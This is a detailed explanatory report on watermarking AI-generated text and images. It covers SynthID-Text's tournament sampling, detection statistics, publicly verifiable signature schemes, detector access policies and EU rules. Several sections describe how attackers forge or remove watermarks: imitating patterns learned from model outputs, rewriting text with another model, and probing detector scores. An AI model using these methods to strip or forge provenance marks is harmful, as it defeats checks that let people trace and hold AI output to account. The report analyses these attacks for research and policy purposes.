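Google DeepMind built the first such watermark that a company used on a large scale, SynthID-Text, and put it into the Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call its method "Tournament sampling". Here is how it might choose the next word after "The weather today was cold and":

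1. The server combines the key with the last four words, "today was cold and", to compute a seed, which is a starting number for a random-number generator.
2. The seed determines three scores, each 0 or 1, for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0, "grey" gets 1, 0, 1, "wet" gets 1, 1, 0 and "windy" gets 0, 0, 1.
3. The server draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so likely words can appear more than once. Suppose it draws "overcast" four times, "grey" twice, and "wet" and "windy" once each.
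4. It pairs the candidates at random, and the higher first score wins. "Grey" beats "overcast", "wet" beats "overcast", "grey" beats "windy", and the last two copies of "overcast" meet each other, so one goes through.
5. The second score decides the next round. "Grey" meets "grey". "Wet" and "overcast" both have a 1, and a random choice picks "wet".
6. In the final, "grey" has a third score of 1 and "wet" has 0, so the model writes "grey".

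The scores of "grey" add up to 2, while those of a word chosen without the key would add up to 1.5 on average. To test a text, the key holder repeats the first two steps at every position, looks up the scores of the word there, and averages them over the whole text.

The random scores are not biased towards any word, so over many seeds each word is still chosen as often as the model's probabilities predict. DeepMind checked this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The thumbs-up rates of the two groups differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance.

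### Short texts and factual texts

Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds instead of three in most of their experiments, which gives 30 scores per word. Suppose that 53% of the scores in a marked text are 1, compared with 50% in an unmarked text. A 200-word text has 6,000 scores. In an unmarked text, about 3,000 of them would be 1, with a standard deviation of √(6,000/4) = 38.7. The marked text has 3,180, which is 4.6 standard deviations more. About one unmarked text in 600,000 would have that many by chance. A 50-word text with an equally strong mark has 795 out of 1,500, which is only 2.3 standard deviations above the expected 750. About one unmarked text in 100 would have that many.

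The watermark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. If both candidates in a first-round match are the same word, the winner's score averages 1/2. If they are different words, their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. In three of these four cases the winner scores 1, so its score averages 3/4. When the model gives two words equal probability, the candidates differ in half of the matches, and the winners average 5/8. When it gives one word a 99% probability, the candidates differ in only 2% of matches, and the winners average 0.505. Going by the first round alone, a text made up of such near-certain choices would have to be about 640 times as long to give the same evidence as a text made up of evenly split ones.

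Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the model has no choice of word that could carry a mark. Computer code offers few such choices outside its comments. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, only the few words it changes can carry a mark.

The problem may grow as models improve, because larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, according to Dathathri and colleagues. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not mark text reliably if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

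### What a match tells the key holder

A match means that Claude probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says a match can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and a match doesn't show what anyone did to the text afterwards. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English essay is fully marked because Claude chose every English word. If a student takes all the ideas from Claude but writes the essay unaided, the essay has no mark. A teacher would therefore need other evidence to determine whose work an essay is.

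Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's statement that its text watermark carries no user data. Image watermarks have more room for identifying information. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that SynthID-O, a version of Google's image watermark for partner companies, can carry a 136-bit message. Thirty-three bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number. When several companies share the watermarking service, the message has to distinguish between them. Whether it also identifies a user depends on what the company puts in it, and anyone who can't read the message has to take the company's word.

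### Forgery without the key

The 200-word test showed that anyone with the key can forge a secret-key watermark. Experiments in 2024 showed that people without the key could often forge one too, because a model's outputs contain the pattern that the key creates.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, assumed an attacker who could send prompts to a watermarked model and read the answers, but had no access to the detector. For less than $50 in fees at January 2024 prices, the attacker could produce new texts that the detector accepted as marked and remove the mark from genuine ones, with an average success rate of over 80% for both. A popular paraphrasing program almost never removed the mark by itself from long texts marked with a scheme that specialists had considered safe, but it succeeded over 80% of the time when it used what the attacker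 had learned from the model's answers. The study covered Kirchenbauer's scheme and its relatives, not SynthID-Text. The three researchers knew of no company that was using a text watermark at the time.

A forger may not need to imitate the pattern. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small edits to marked texts to make them false or reverse their meaning. About 94% still passed the watermark test, and when the researchers read 100 of the results, 92 were fluent and inaccurate. Companies want watermarks to survive light editing by students, but this also lets someone turn a marked text into slander without removing the watermark.

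Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single test can't both tolerate edits and guarantee that a company's model wrote the exact text. They recommend a tolerant test for finding AI-written text and a strict one for blaming a company. Claude's watermark fits the first purpose, judging by Anthropic's cautious description of a match.

### Attacks on newer text watermarks

*DITTO* (2025) found that forgery was also highly effective against SynthID-Text, which works differently from Kirchenbauer's scheme. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports an effective forgery method that requires no access to the watermark's details or the detector. Dathathri and colleagues had already listed imitation, forgery and removal as weaknesses of watermarks like theirs.

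The success rate of a forgery method can overstate how convincing its forgeries are. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks using the same measures and used software to judge the quality of the resulting texts. When one method was tested against an older family of watermarks, the detector accepted 98–100% of the forgeries, but only 47–64% were both accepted and well enough written. The poorly written ones might not fool an attentive reader.

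Removing a watermark was easier. Li and colleagues found that asking an ordinary language model to rewrite the text was the best general way to remove the watermark while keeping the quality, ahead of more specialised attacks. This method doesn't require knowing the key, and Aaronson had pointed out the weakness in 2022.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined whether a court could rely on such marks. The detector found SynthID's mark in only about 20% of the marked texts. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased texts that had never been marked (10 of 184).

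Those poor figures come from a version of SynthID in MarkLLM, a research toolkit, not from Google's live system. The detection rate was only 20% before any attack, which suggests that the set-up or the choice of texts was unfavourable. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which SynthID's detection rate fell to about 50% after one kind of paraphrasing and 23% after translation. The rate depends on the set-up, but both results indicate that someone who wants to remove a text watermark has a good chance of succeeding. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

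### Google's figures for images

Pictures are much easier to mark than text, because they contain far more detail that can change without anyone noticing. Google's image watermark uses two neural networks instead of a tournament. The encoder adds a faint pattern to the finished picture, and the decoder checks for it. By October 2025 Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way.

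Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 ordinary kinds of edit, including cropping, rotation, compression and colour changes. They set the decoder to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each edit varied at random, and in 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. The best rival detected 90.62% and 83.37%. SynthID-O detected 98.06% in the hardest category, combinations of edits at full strength.

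These results are impressive for everyday use, but DeepMind was testing its own product, and the edits were not attempts to defeat it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive. They also expect detectors to check most of the content people share online, so false alarms matter. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures at this setting would wrongly flag about a million, although Gowal and colleagues describe ways for the detector to decline to answer when the result is unclear.

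Most evidence on forging image marks comes from academic schemes. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) surveys several successful forgeries, one of which needed only a single marked picture. DeepMind trained its encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so that copying the mark to another picture is less likely to work. A company could also keep a fingerprint of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the fingerprint matches too. This would stop many forgeries, but it would require a large database, which couldn't keep every fingerprint forever.

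### Using several keys, and replacing old ones

A company can make its watermark harder to forge by using several keys, because an outsider then sees a mixture of patterns. In an experiment by Pang and colleagues, forgery succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three and almost never with more than seven. But the extra keys made the watermark easier to remove. Removal succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven.

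*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) presents a better way to use a small set of keys. The company picks one key at random for each request and accepts a text as its own only if exactly one key matches. A forger who has learned from texts marked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several of them, so the company rejects it. With four keys, the success rate for forging harmful texts fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%. In a small test on images, it fell from 100% to 2%.

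The mathematical limit on the forger's success is higher than the measured rate. With four keys, the limit is (3/4)³, or 42%, assuming that the forger can't sort the texts by key and that the keys' results are independent. Aremu and colleagues also didn't test whether the watermark could be removed, so the trade-off that Pang and colleagues found may still apply.

Changing the key from time to time also limits how much an imitator can learn about any one key. But a text doesn't show which key marked it, so the company has to try them all, which meant 60 keys in the earlier example of monthly changes. At a threshold of four standard deviations, checking with one key wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked texts, and checking with 60 flags about 190. To bring the total back to three, the company has to raise the threshold to about 4.9 standard deviations. A marked text then needs to be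 about 50% longer to be detected, say 300 words instead of 200.

That is tolerable for essays, but not for short messages. A more serious problem is that old keys remain dangerous. If a key is stolen, the company can't stop accepting it without losing the ability to verify the genuine texts it marked with that key, because it can't tell which texts are older than the theft. Aremu and colleagues also note that nobody knows how many marked texts a company can safely release before it should change keys.

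Image watermarks have a similar problem because DeepMind can improve its decoder at any time but can't recall pictures that an older encoder has marked. Gowal and colleagues expect that they will have to detect several versions at once, and a weakness in an old version may persist as long as DeepMind accepts that version's marks.

### What an attacker learns from a detector

A detector's answers leak information that can help an attacker even if the key stays secret. Pang and colleagues tested this on three older text watermarks, using detectors that returned a score with each answer. Forging a watermark succeeded 85–98% of the time and took about three queries per token, or about 600 for a 200-token text. Removing one succeeded 96–100% of the time and took 1.5 to 2.7 queries per token.

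Pang and colleagues then added a little random noise to the scores. The detector computed the noise from the text and a secret, so scoring the same text twice gave the same result and an attacker couldn't average the noise away. In one test, this reduced successful forgeries from nearly all to none, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise worked less well against attempts to remove the watermark, and an attacker who made many more queries might get around it. The researchers also recommended limiting the number of queries and checking users' identities, so that nobody could avoid the limits by opening many accounts.

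OpenAI worried about this from the start. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that the simplest arrangement would be a web page where anyone could paste in a text, but that the company was "leery" because attackers could use it too.

### How far secrecy helps

The case for keeping the key itself secret is strong, because the key helps people both forge and remove watermarks. Without the key, a forger has to collect outputs, do some technical work and risk failure.

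Keeping the detector closed does much less to prevent watermark removal, since any good language model can rewrite a text. It also doesn't stop a determined forger who can imitate the mark from a model's public outputs. Closing the detector therefore stops only some attacks, and it prevents honest users from checking texts. Limiting queries and hiding the exact score would keep much of the benefit of a closed detector while still letting them check.

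The objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't fully audit the answers. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that watermarking without common standards and independent audits could become "a symbol of oversight rather than a mechanism of accountability". Some auditing is possible without the key. Researchers with access to the detector could generate a thousand texts with Claude, mix them with a thousand human ones and submit them without saying which is which. This would show whether the detector often made mistakes, but not whether a company that answered honestly during the test later lied about a text in a lawsuit.

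A company would prefer to find no match if it is accused over its model's output, and a match if it is suing a rival for training on its model's outputs.

A court could order the company to give its key to an independent expert, but the company could still falsify the result. It could hide a genuine match by handing over the wrong key, or invent a match by trying random keys until one fit the text. If one unmarked text in 33,000 passes the test, this would take about 33,000 attempts, which a computer could make easily. The expert could catch both tricks by testing the key on other texts that the model is known to have written in the same period. The problem of separate keys for separate customers would remain unless the company had committed to its keys beforehand.

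A court that can compel a company to hand over keys and records can check a good deal, even with a secret-key watermark. A newspaper, or a foreign government whose orders the company can ignore, has to rely on the company's answer.

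## 2023 to 2026: watermarks that anyone can check

If a watermark worked like a digital signature, a newspaper could check it without relying on the company's answer. Researchers have been trying to build such a watermark for text since 2023. This is difficult because a signature covers the exact words of a text, so it fails when someone edits them. A test that tolerates edits also makes forgery easier.

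### A signature hidden in the choice of phrases

The scheme that Fairoze and colleagues first published in October 2023 hides a real digital signature in the text. The company keeps the signing key secret and publishes everything else, including the public key and the hash functions. With the settings of the most compact version, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 characters in the normal way, for example "The minister was".
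2. The company's server hashes these characters and signs the hash. The signature is 328 bits long.
3. The server combines the signature with a second hash of the same 16 characters, which makes its bits look random.
4. The model proposes the next 16 characters. The server hashes them, along with any earlier pieces, to get two bits. If these match the first two bits of the disguised signature, the piece stays. If not, the model proposes another. This takes four attempts on average, because two bits have four possible values.
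5. The server repeats this for the next two bits, until the text carries the whole signature.

To check a text, software hashes its pieces in the same way to read the bits, removes the disguise and tests the signature with the public key. If the start of the signed passage is unknown, the software tries every starting point.

At two bits per piece, the 328-bit signature needs 164 pieces of 16 characters. With the opening, that comes to 2,640 characters, or about 440 English words at six characters per word, including the space. An error-correcting code lets the server leave a couple of pieces mismatched where the model has no real choice of words, but it lengthens the signature to 360 bits and the passage to about 480 words. In the experiments, a signature took about 1,000 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. Even by the lower estimate, most e-mails and chatbot answers would be too short to hold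 a signature.

A long text can carry several signatures in a row. An excerpt from the middle may cut off a signature at each end, so it has to be about twice as long as the text that carries one signature, or 880 words, to guarantee that it contains a complete one.

In return, a false match on an innocent text is practically impossible. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the underlying signature and that the hash functions behave like random functions. If each piece also leaves the model enough choice, nobody without the public key can distinguish marked text from ordinary output. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with a small model, Mistral 7B, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 texts for each setting. Average grades were between 27 and 40 out of 100 for all versions, including the unmarked one, and none was clearly better.

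### One changed word and sixteen copied characters

The mark is fragile because each hash depends on all the earlier pieces, so changing one word scrambles most of what the checker reads after it. If an editor changes each word with 1% probability, a 440-word passage has about a 1% chance of surviving intact (0.99⁴⁴⁰). Fairoze and colleagues accept that removing the mark is easy and recommend the scheme for long texts that nobody has a reason to alter.

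It is also easier to forge than the paper suggests. With these settings, the theorem guarantees only that a forgery shares 16 characters with a genuine text, although the paper says a forger would have to copy most of one. The signature covers only those opening characters, and the other 2,624 carry the signature. A forger who has a genuine text that begins "The minister was" can read the signature bits from it, keep those three words and have another model write a different continuation that carries the same bits. This takes about four attempts per piece, as it does for the company, and requires no secret key.

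Fairoze and colleagues noticed a version of this attack in which the forger replaces one piece at a time. They tried to hinder it by making each hash depend on the earlier pieces, but this doesn't stop a forger who rewrites the whole passage from left to right. Signing a longer opening would force the forger to copy more, but the passage would have to be even longer.

### Separate networks for marking and checking

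Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, replaced the two keys with two neural networks. The company keeps the first network secret. This network takes a few consecutive words and classifies the last one as favoured or not, and the model then chooses favoured words more often, as in Kirchenbauer's scheme. The company publishes the second network, which takes a whole text and outputs only whether it has a watermark.

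The company can easily train the public network with labels from the secret one. Working out the secret network from the public one is harder, because a verdict on a whole text doesn't show which words were favoured. The test depends on the overall share of favoured words, so it needs only 200 tokens and should tolerate some editing. In tests with three models, the public network wrongly flagged 0.1–1.2% of unmarked texts and missed 0.4–4.7% of marked ones, which is slightly worse than a detector with the key.

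Liu and colleagues call this scheme "unforgeable", which is a strong word for a claim supported by experiments and not a proof. They tried to reconstruct the secret rule by training an imitation on the public network's outputs and by analysing word frequencies. Both methods mostly failed unless the secret network used very few words at a time. But a forger may not need the rule, because anyone with the public network can run it privately, check the score it gives a text and keep changing words until the text passes.

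### Votes for a signed record

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DHMARK*, tried to combine a signature with a test that tolerates edits. They put the signature in a public registry instead of the text. For each text, the company picks a 32-bit number and publishes a signed record of it, tied to details such as the prompt and the model. The text then carries evidence for that number:

1. Software turns the 32 bits into 96 yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the sum of three particular bits is odd.
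2. Every word the model might write next counts as a vote for "yes" or "no" on one of the questions. The server prefers words that vote for the right answer.
3. A checker collects the votes, takes the majority on each question and compares the results with the answers for each signed record.

Changing a few words loses a few votes but usually leaves the majorities intact. In a test with 30 prompts and texts of 2,000 tokens, the prototype accepted all the unedited texts and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of alteration, such as replacing a tenth of the tokens. Fu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing or translation.

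The prototype also rejected all 90 control texts, but this is weak evidence about false alarms. An unmarked text should agree with any record on about half the questions by chance, so the default threshold of 50% should have let through roughly half of the unmarked texts, and a threshold of 30% nearly all of them. The prototype rejected every one at both thresholds, so something other than the score seems to have caused the rejections. The security proof doesn't cover either threshold, because it requires one above 50%.

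A deeper problem is that the company needs to keep the votes unpredictable while letting the public check them. If forgers could predict the votes, they could choose words with the correct ones. But a word has only 192 possible votes (96 questions with two answers each), so anyone who can check a vote can find the right one by trying them all. The prototype has only a placeholder for this part of the design. Fu and colleagues concede that if anyone can work out the votes, a forger can write text to match an existing record. The signature then guarantees only that nobody but the company can add a record. Attaching a proof to each vote might solve this, but the proofs would have to accompany the text, and people would lose them as they lose metadata.

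### Codes and signatures that tolerate errors

Cryptographers have looked for a more principled way to make watermarks survive edits. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message. The simplest repeats each bit three times, so a recipient who gets 101 can tell that the sender meant 1. Such repetition would leave a visible pattern in a model's choice of words. To avoid this, Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), which also correct errors but produce output that looks random to anyone without the key. A server can therefore use this output in place of the random numbers that normally select words.

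The known constructions rely on a problem called learning parity with noise, according to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026). The task is to find a secret string of bits from many statements about whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, when a fraction of the statements are false. This would be easy if all the statements were true, but cryptographers believe the false ones make it very hard.

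Christ and Gunn also showed how to combine such a code with a digital signature, so that anyone can attribute a text to its source. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that makes all the code's keys public and keeps only the signing key secret. Its proof covers an idealised model in which every next symbol is equally likely, which is far from true of real language.

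A code can repair damage to the signature, but the signature still covers exact words. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that this is why earlier designs with signatures, including Christ and Gunn's, do not survive edits. They propose instead that a text counts as forged only if it passes the test and is far from everything the model wrote, so a lightly edited text may pass without being a forgery.

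To meet this definition, Lin and colleagues use a hash that shows whether two texts differ in only a few places. The company signs this hash instead of an ordinary one, and a checker accepts a text whose hash is close enough to the signed one. They prove that one version of their scheme has a public checking key, resists forgery and survives substitutions. The proof doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, and the work is entirely theoretical.

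Pang and colleagues showed with secret-key watermarks that small edits can still reverse a text's meaning. Lin and colleagues address this by letting the checker recover the model's original passage. If somebody changes "never" to "often" in a marked sentence, a reader can see both versions and decide whom to blame. This seems more useful to a court than a yes-or-no result.

Fairoze and colleagues outlined a similar design for pictures in 2025. A neural network summarises the picture in a list of numbers that ordinary edits barely change. The company signs the list, then hides both the list and the signature in the picture. This resists forgery only if nobody can make a different picture with a similar summary, but neural networks are easy to fool with small, deliberate changes.

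### Proving that the company ran the test correctly

Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, kept the watermark's key secret and used a zero-knowledge proof to try to make the company's answer trustworthy. Such a proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret.

For example, with the earlier ElGamal numbers, the public key is 14, and the company wants to prove that it knows the private key, 9, for which 3⁹ modulo 17 is 14.

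1. The company picks a random number, 4, and sends the doubter 3⁴ modulo 17, which is 13.
2. The doubter picks a random number, 2, and sends it to the company.
3. The company multiplies its private key by 2, adds 4 and sends the remainder after division by 16, which is 6.
4. The doubter computes 3⁶ modulo 17 and 13 × 14² modulo 17. Both are 15, so the proof passes.

The company had to send the 13 before it saw the doubter's number, so an impostor would have had to guess that number in advance. With numbers of realistic size, the guess would almost certainly be wrong. But the doubter learns nothing about the private key, because anyone could have chosen the 2 and the 6 first and then used the public key to calculate a matching 13.

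PVMark uses more elaborate proofs to cover a whole watermark test. The company publishes a hash of its watermark key in advance, which commits it to that key. When it tests a text, it publishes the count of favoured words and proves four things about its calculation:

- **Mapping:** if the watermark carries a message, the company assigned each word to the right part of the message, using a table it had committed to.
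- **Random numbers:** it computed each word's number correctly from the secret key and the neighbouring words.
- **Comparison:** it compared each number with the threshold correctly to decide whether the word was favoured.
- **Summation:** it added up the favoured words correctly.

Anyone can check the proof and work out the score from the count. For a text of 2,000 tokens, preparing and producing the proof took about 30 seconds with Kirchenbauer's watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. For 200 tokens, it took roughly 16 and 32 seconds. Checking took less than two seconds. The proofs for 200 tokens with Kirchenbauer's watermark were between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes, depending on the method. These times are short enough for a lawsuit, but a platform that wanted proofs for a million short posts a day would need up to 370 such servers for SynthID-Text, or fewer if it could reuse some of the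 preparation.

Duan and colleagues stress that PVMark is "not a publicly detectable scheme", since the key holder still has to run the test and can refuse. A company would also have to adopt PVMark before marking any text, because it replaces the watermark's random-number generator with one that suits the proofs. A proof covers only the key that the company committed to, so it wouldn't reveal whether the company had marked some customers' texts with a different key.

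Publishing the exact count also helps attackers, so a company that used PVMark would need to limit who could request a proof.

### Whether public checking makes removal easier

Liu and colleagues assumed that access to the detector makes the mark easier to remove, since anyone who had it could keep editing until the mark was gone. They therefore tested removal only by people without it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), however, notes that knowing the public key does not weaken the robustness of Fairoze's text scheme. This is true but not very reassuring, because that scheme promises only that the mark survives if a long passage stays intact.

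Milis and colleagues measured the effect for statistical watermarks by attacking four versions of Aaronson's and Kirchenbauer's schemes, using a thousand texts for each kind of attack. The table gives the range of success rates.

| What the attacker can see | Removal by rewriting | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% |
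| Every word's score | over 99% | 16–99% | 6–79% |

A yes-or-no answer from a detector helped people remove watermarks a little, mainly because they knew when they could stop. But rewriting the text usually worked without a detector, so secrecy mostly protects against people who want to remove a watermark with very few changes. Preventing forgery is a better reason for secrecy, though forgery was practical only with the word scores.

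Anyone who can run a statistical detector on their own computer can generally see its scores. This favours a public service that gives only yes-or-no answers over a published key, but somebody has to run the service.

Milis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company has two keys and picks one at random for each word. It publishes one key and keeps the other secret, so anyone can test for half of the watermark, but only the company can test for both halves. A forger who has only the published key strengthens only that half, and the company can detect the forgery from the imbalance. In the experiments, almost all texts forged with the strongest method passed the ordinary test, but checking for the imbalance caught most of the forgeries. The method offers no cryptographic guarantee, and outsiders would still have to trust the company when it declared a text forged.

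As of late 2026, no large provider appears to use any of these schemes. Milis and colleagues list the text watermarks of Google, Anthropic and Meta among those in production, and all three rely on secret keys. They conclude that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable all at once. Their compromise would be the easiest to introduce, at least for Meta, because Meta's TextSeal watermark already uses two keys.

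## 2025 and 2026: who may use the detectors, by company policy and by law

The watermarks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on secret keys, so outsiders can check for them only through a service run by someone who has the key. When Google launched its SynthID Detector in May 2025, it admitted only early testers and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list (*SynthID Detector*). By December 2026 anyone could check pictures and sound from several companies, but hardly anyone could check text. European law encouraged the wider access but also allows companies to keep text checks restricted.

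### Google's public portal

Google opened the detector to everybody on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector is a website that tests a picture, video or sound recording for the SynthID watermark. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Apple will follow soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as a partner, but the detector's front page did not list it in October.

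*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of the portal have to sign in, can make only a limited number of checks a day and may not use software to check files in bulk. They learn whether the portal found a watermark and, only for video and sound, which segments carry one. Google deletes the file after returning the result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.

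Most of these conditions make forgery and removal harder by limiting what an attacker can learn from the detector. The fingerprint might help Google notice someone who keeps uploading altered copies of one picture. But it also gives Google some record, for a day, of what people checked, and the sign-in could connect that record to a name. A journalist checking a leaked video might prefer to leave neither the record nor their name.

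People can also check files in Google's Gemini app, its Chrome browser and its search engine. In March 2026, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* listed the Gemini app's limit as about ten images, ten videos and ten audio recordings in 24 hours. Rijo reports that Google now receives about a million requests a day. The portal can, very rarely, find a watermark that isn't there, according to its instructions, which give no error rate.

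The portal also doesn't help with content from companies outside the scheme. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, compared the main detectors in late summer and found that Meta and TikTok each had a detector for their own watermarks. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to upload it to three or four companies. The EBU also found that Google's detector missed an AI picture that someone had photographed on a screen.

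### Whose key marks a partner's picture?

Google and OpenAI have not said publicly whether OpenAI marks its pictures with Google's key or with its own. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company's own checking page looks for SynthID watermarks that originate from OpenAI, so the two companies' marks must differ in some way. They might use different keys, or they might equally share a key and differ in the hidden message.

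This would matter after a theft, which would discredit every partner's marks if they share a key but only one company's if they don't.

In either case, Google can test for every partner's mark through its portal, so it could probably forge OpenAI's mark or deny that a genuine one is present. OpenAI has presumably judged that Google wouldn't risk its reputation by doing either, but the portal's users have to make the same judgement without having seen the contract.

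The arrangement might help outsiders, because Google and OpenAI are rivals and each offers a test for OpenAI's marks. A newspaper that doubts one company's answer can use the other's test, but this is a check only if the two tests run independently. OpenAI has not said how its page works, and if the page forwards each picture to Google, both answers come from Google.

### The detectors at OpenAI and Anthropic

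OpenAI opened its checking page for pictures in May 2026 and added sound in July. The page now checks the content credentials in PDF files too, and developers can connect their own software to it. According to OpenAI, checks are free up to a limit, the company does not store the files "unless legally required", and the marks contain no details about the user or the prompt.

In October OpenAI introduced textGrain, a secret-key watermark for text, which it applies to ChatGPT's output in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. An American teacher with access to both detectors could therefore find Claude's mark in an essay, but would usually find no mark in one written by ChatGPT.

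Few teachers have access to either detector. Anthropic's private preview is for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and "EU civil society groups", and for selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study how well text marking works or how people understand the results. One of OpenAI's first partners is Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, who helped show in 2024 that an outsider could cheaply forge earlier text watermarks.

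| Detector | What it checks | Who can use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Pictures, video and sound from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
| OpenAI's checking page | Pictures, sound and PDFs from OpenAI | Anyone, within usage limits |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text with the textGrain watermark | Approved research and academic institutions |
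| Anthropic's file checker | Claude's content credentials | Anyone, in their own browser |
| Anthropic's text detector | Text with Claude's watermark | Approved organisations of the listed kinds |

### Is it right to keep text detectors closed?

Both companies could say that too many people would misread the results. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked passages, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked ones, and 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words.

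If a school checks 1,000 homework answers of this length and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them, the detector flags about 80 of those 100 and nine of the 900 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If the cheats first change a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 17 of their answers and the same nine honest ones, so about a third of the accusations are false. A school could reduce false accusations by choosing a stricter threshold, if OpenAI allowed it, but would then catch even fewer cheats.

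Detection also depends on the language. OpenAI translated 500 prompts into all the EU's official languages and, at the same false-alarm rate, detected 69% of the marked texts in Spanish and 42% in Romanian. OpenAI can strengthen the mark in languages where it is weak.

These are good reasons to warn people about the results but weaker reasons to keep the detector from them, since a school's staff can misread a result as easily as a parent can. Closing the detector also puts the accused at a disadvantage. If a university with access uses it against a student, the student can't repeat the test, try it on other essays or find out how often it is wrong about people who write in a similar way. A public test that returned only yes or no, along with its error rate, would help the student and, judging by the experiments of Milis and colleagues, would not help forgers much.

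OpenAI's caution may be temporary, since its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the approach as phased. The company also plans to publish the textGrain software, which would let outsiders study the method. They still couldn't check a text, because they would lack the key.

### The European rules and their dates

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated, but doesn't specify who must be able to detect it. The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted as independent experts and which appeared on June 10, 2026. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and others have to show it in some other way.

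The legal duty began on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That transition is now over, and a company that still doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

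The European Commission (2026) list of signatories to the Code grew from about 190 at the end of July to 266 by November 18. Only 103 signed the part for companies that provide AI systems. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but not Apple, Nvidia, Kakao or TikTok's owner ByteDance. So only two of the five companies whose media Google's portal covers or will soon cover have promised to follow the Code. The AI Act also applies to the others if they offer AI systems in the EU, but the more specific promises below do not.

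**Signing keys.** Under sub-measure 1.1.1, companies sign the metadata in their files and keep the private keys confidential. The sub-measure exempts software that runs on the customer's own computer, where the company may be unable to protect the key. This exception is realistic, since the owner of a computer can usually extract a key from it, but signatures made with such a key prove little.

Sub-measure 2.1.1 lets a company provide its detector as a public specification, as software or as a cloud service. Companies with secret-key watermarks have good reason to choose the cloud, because the other two forms could reveal the key. Detection must be free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if its running costs are high.

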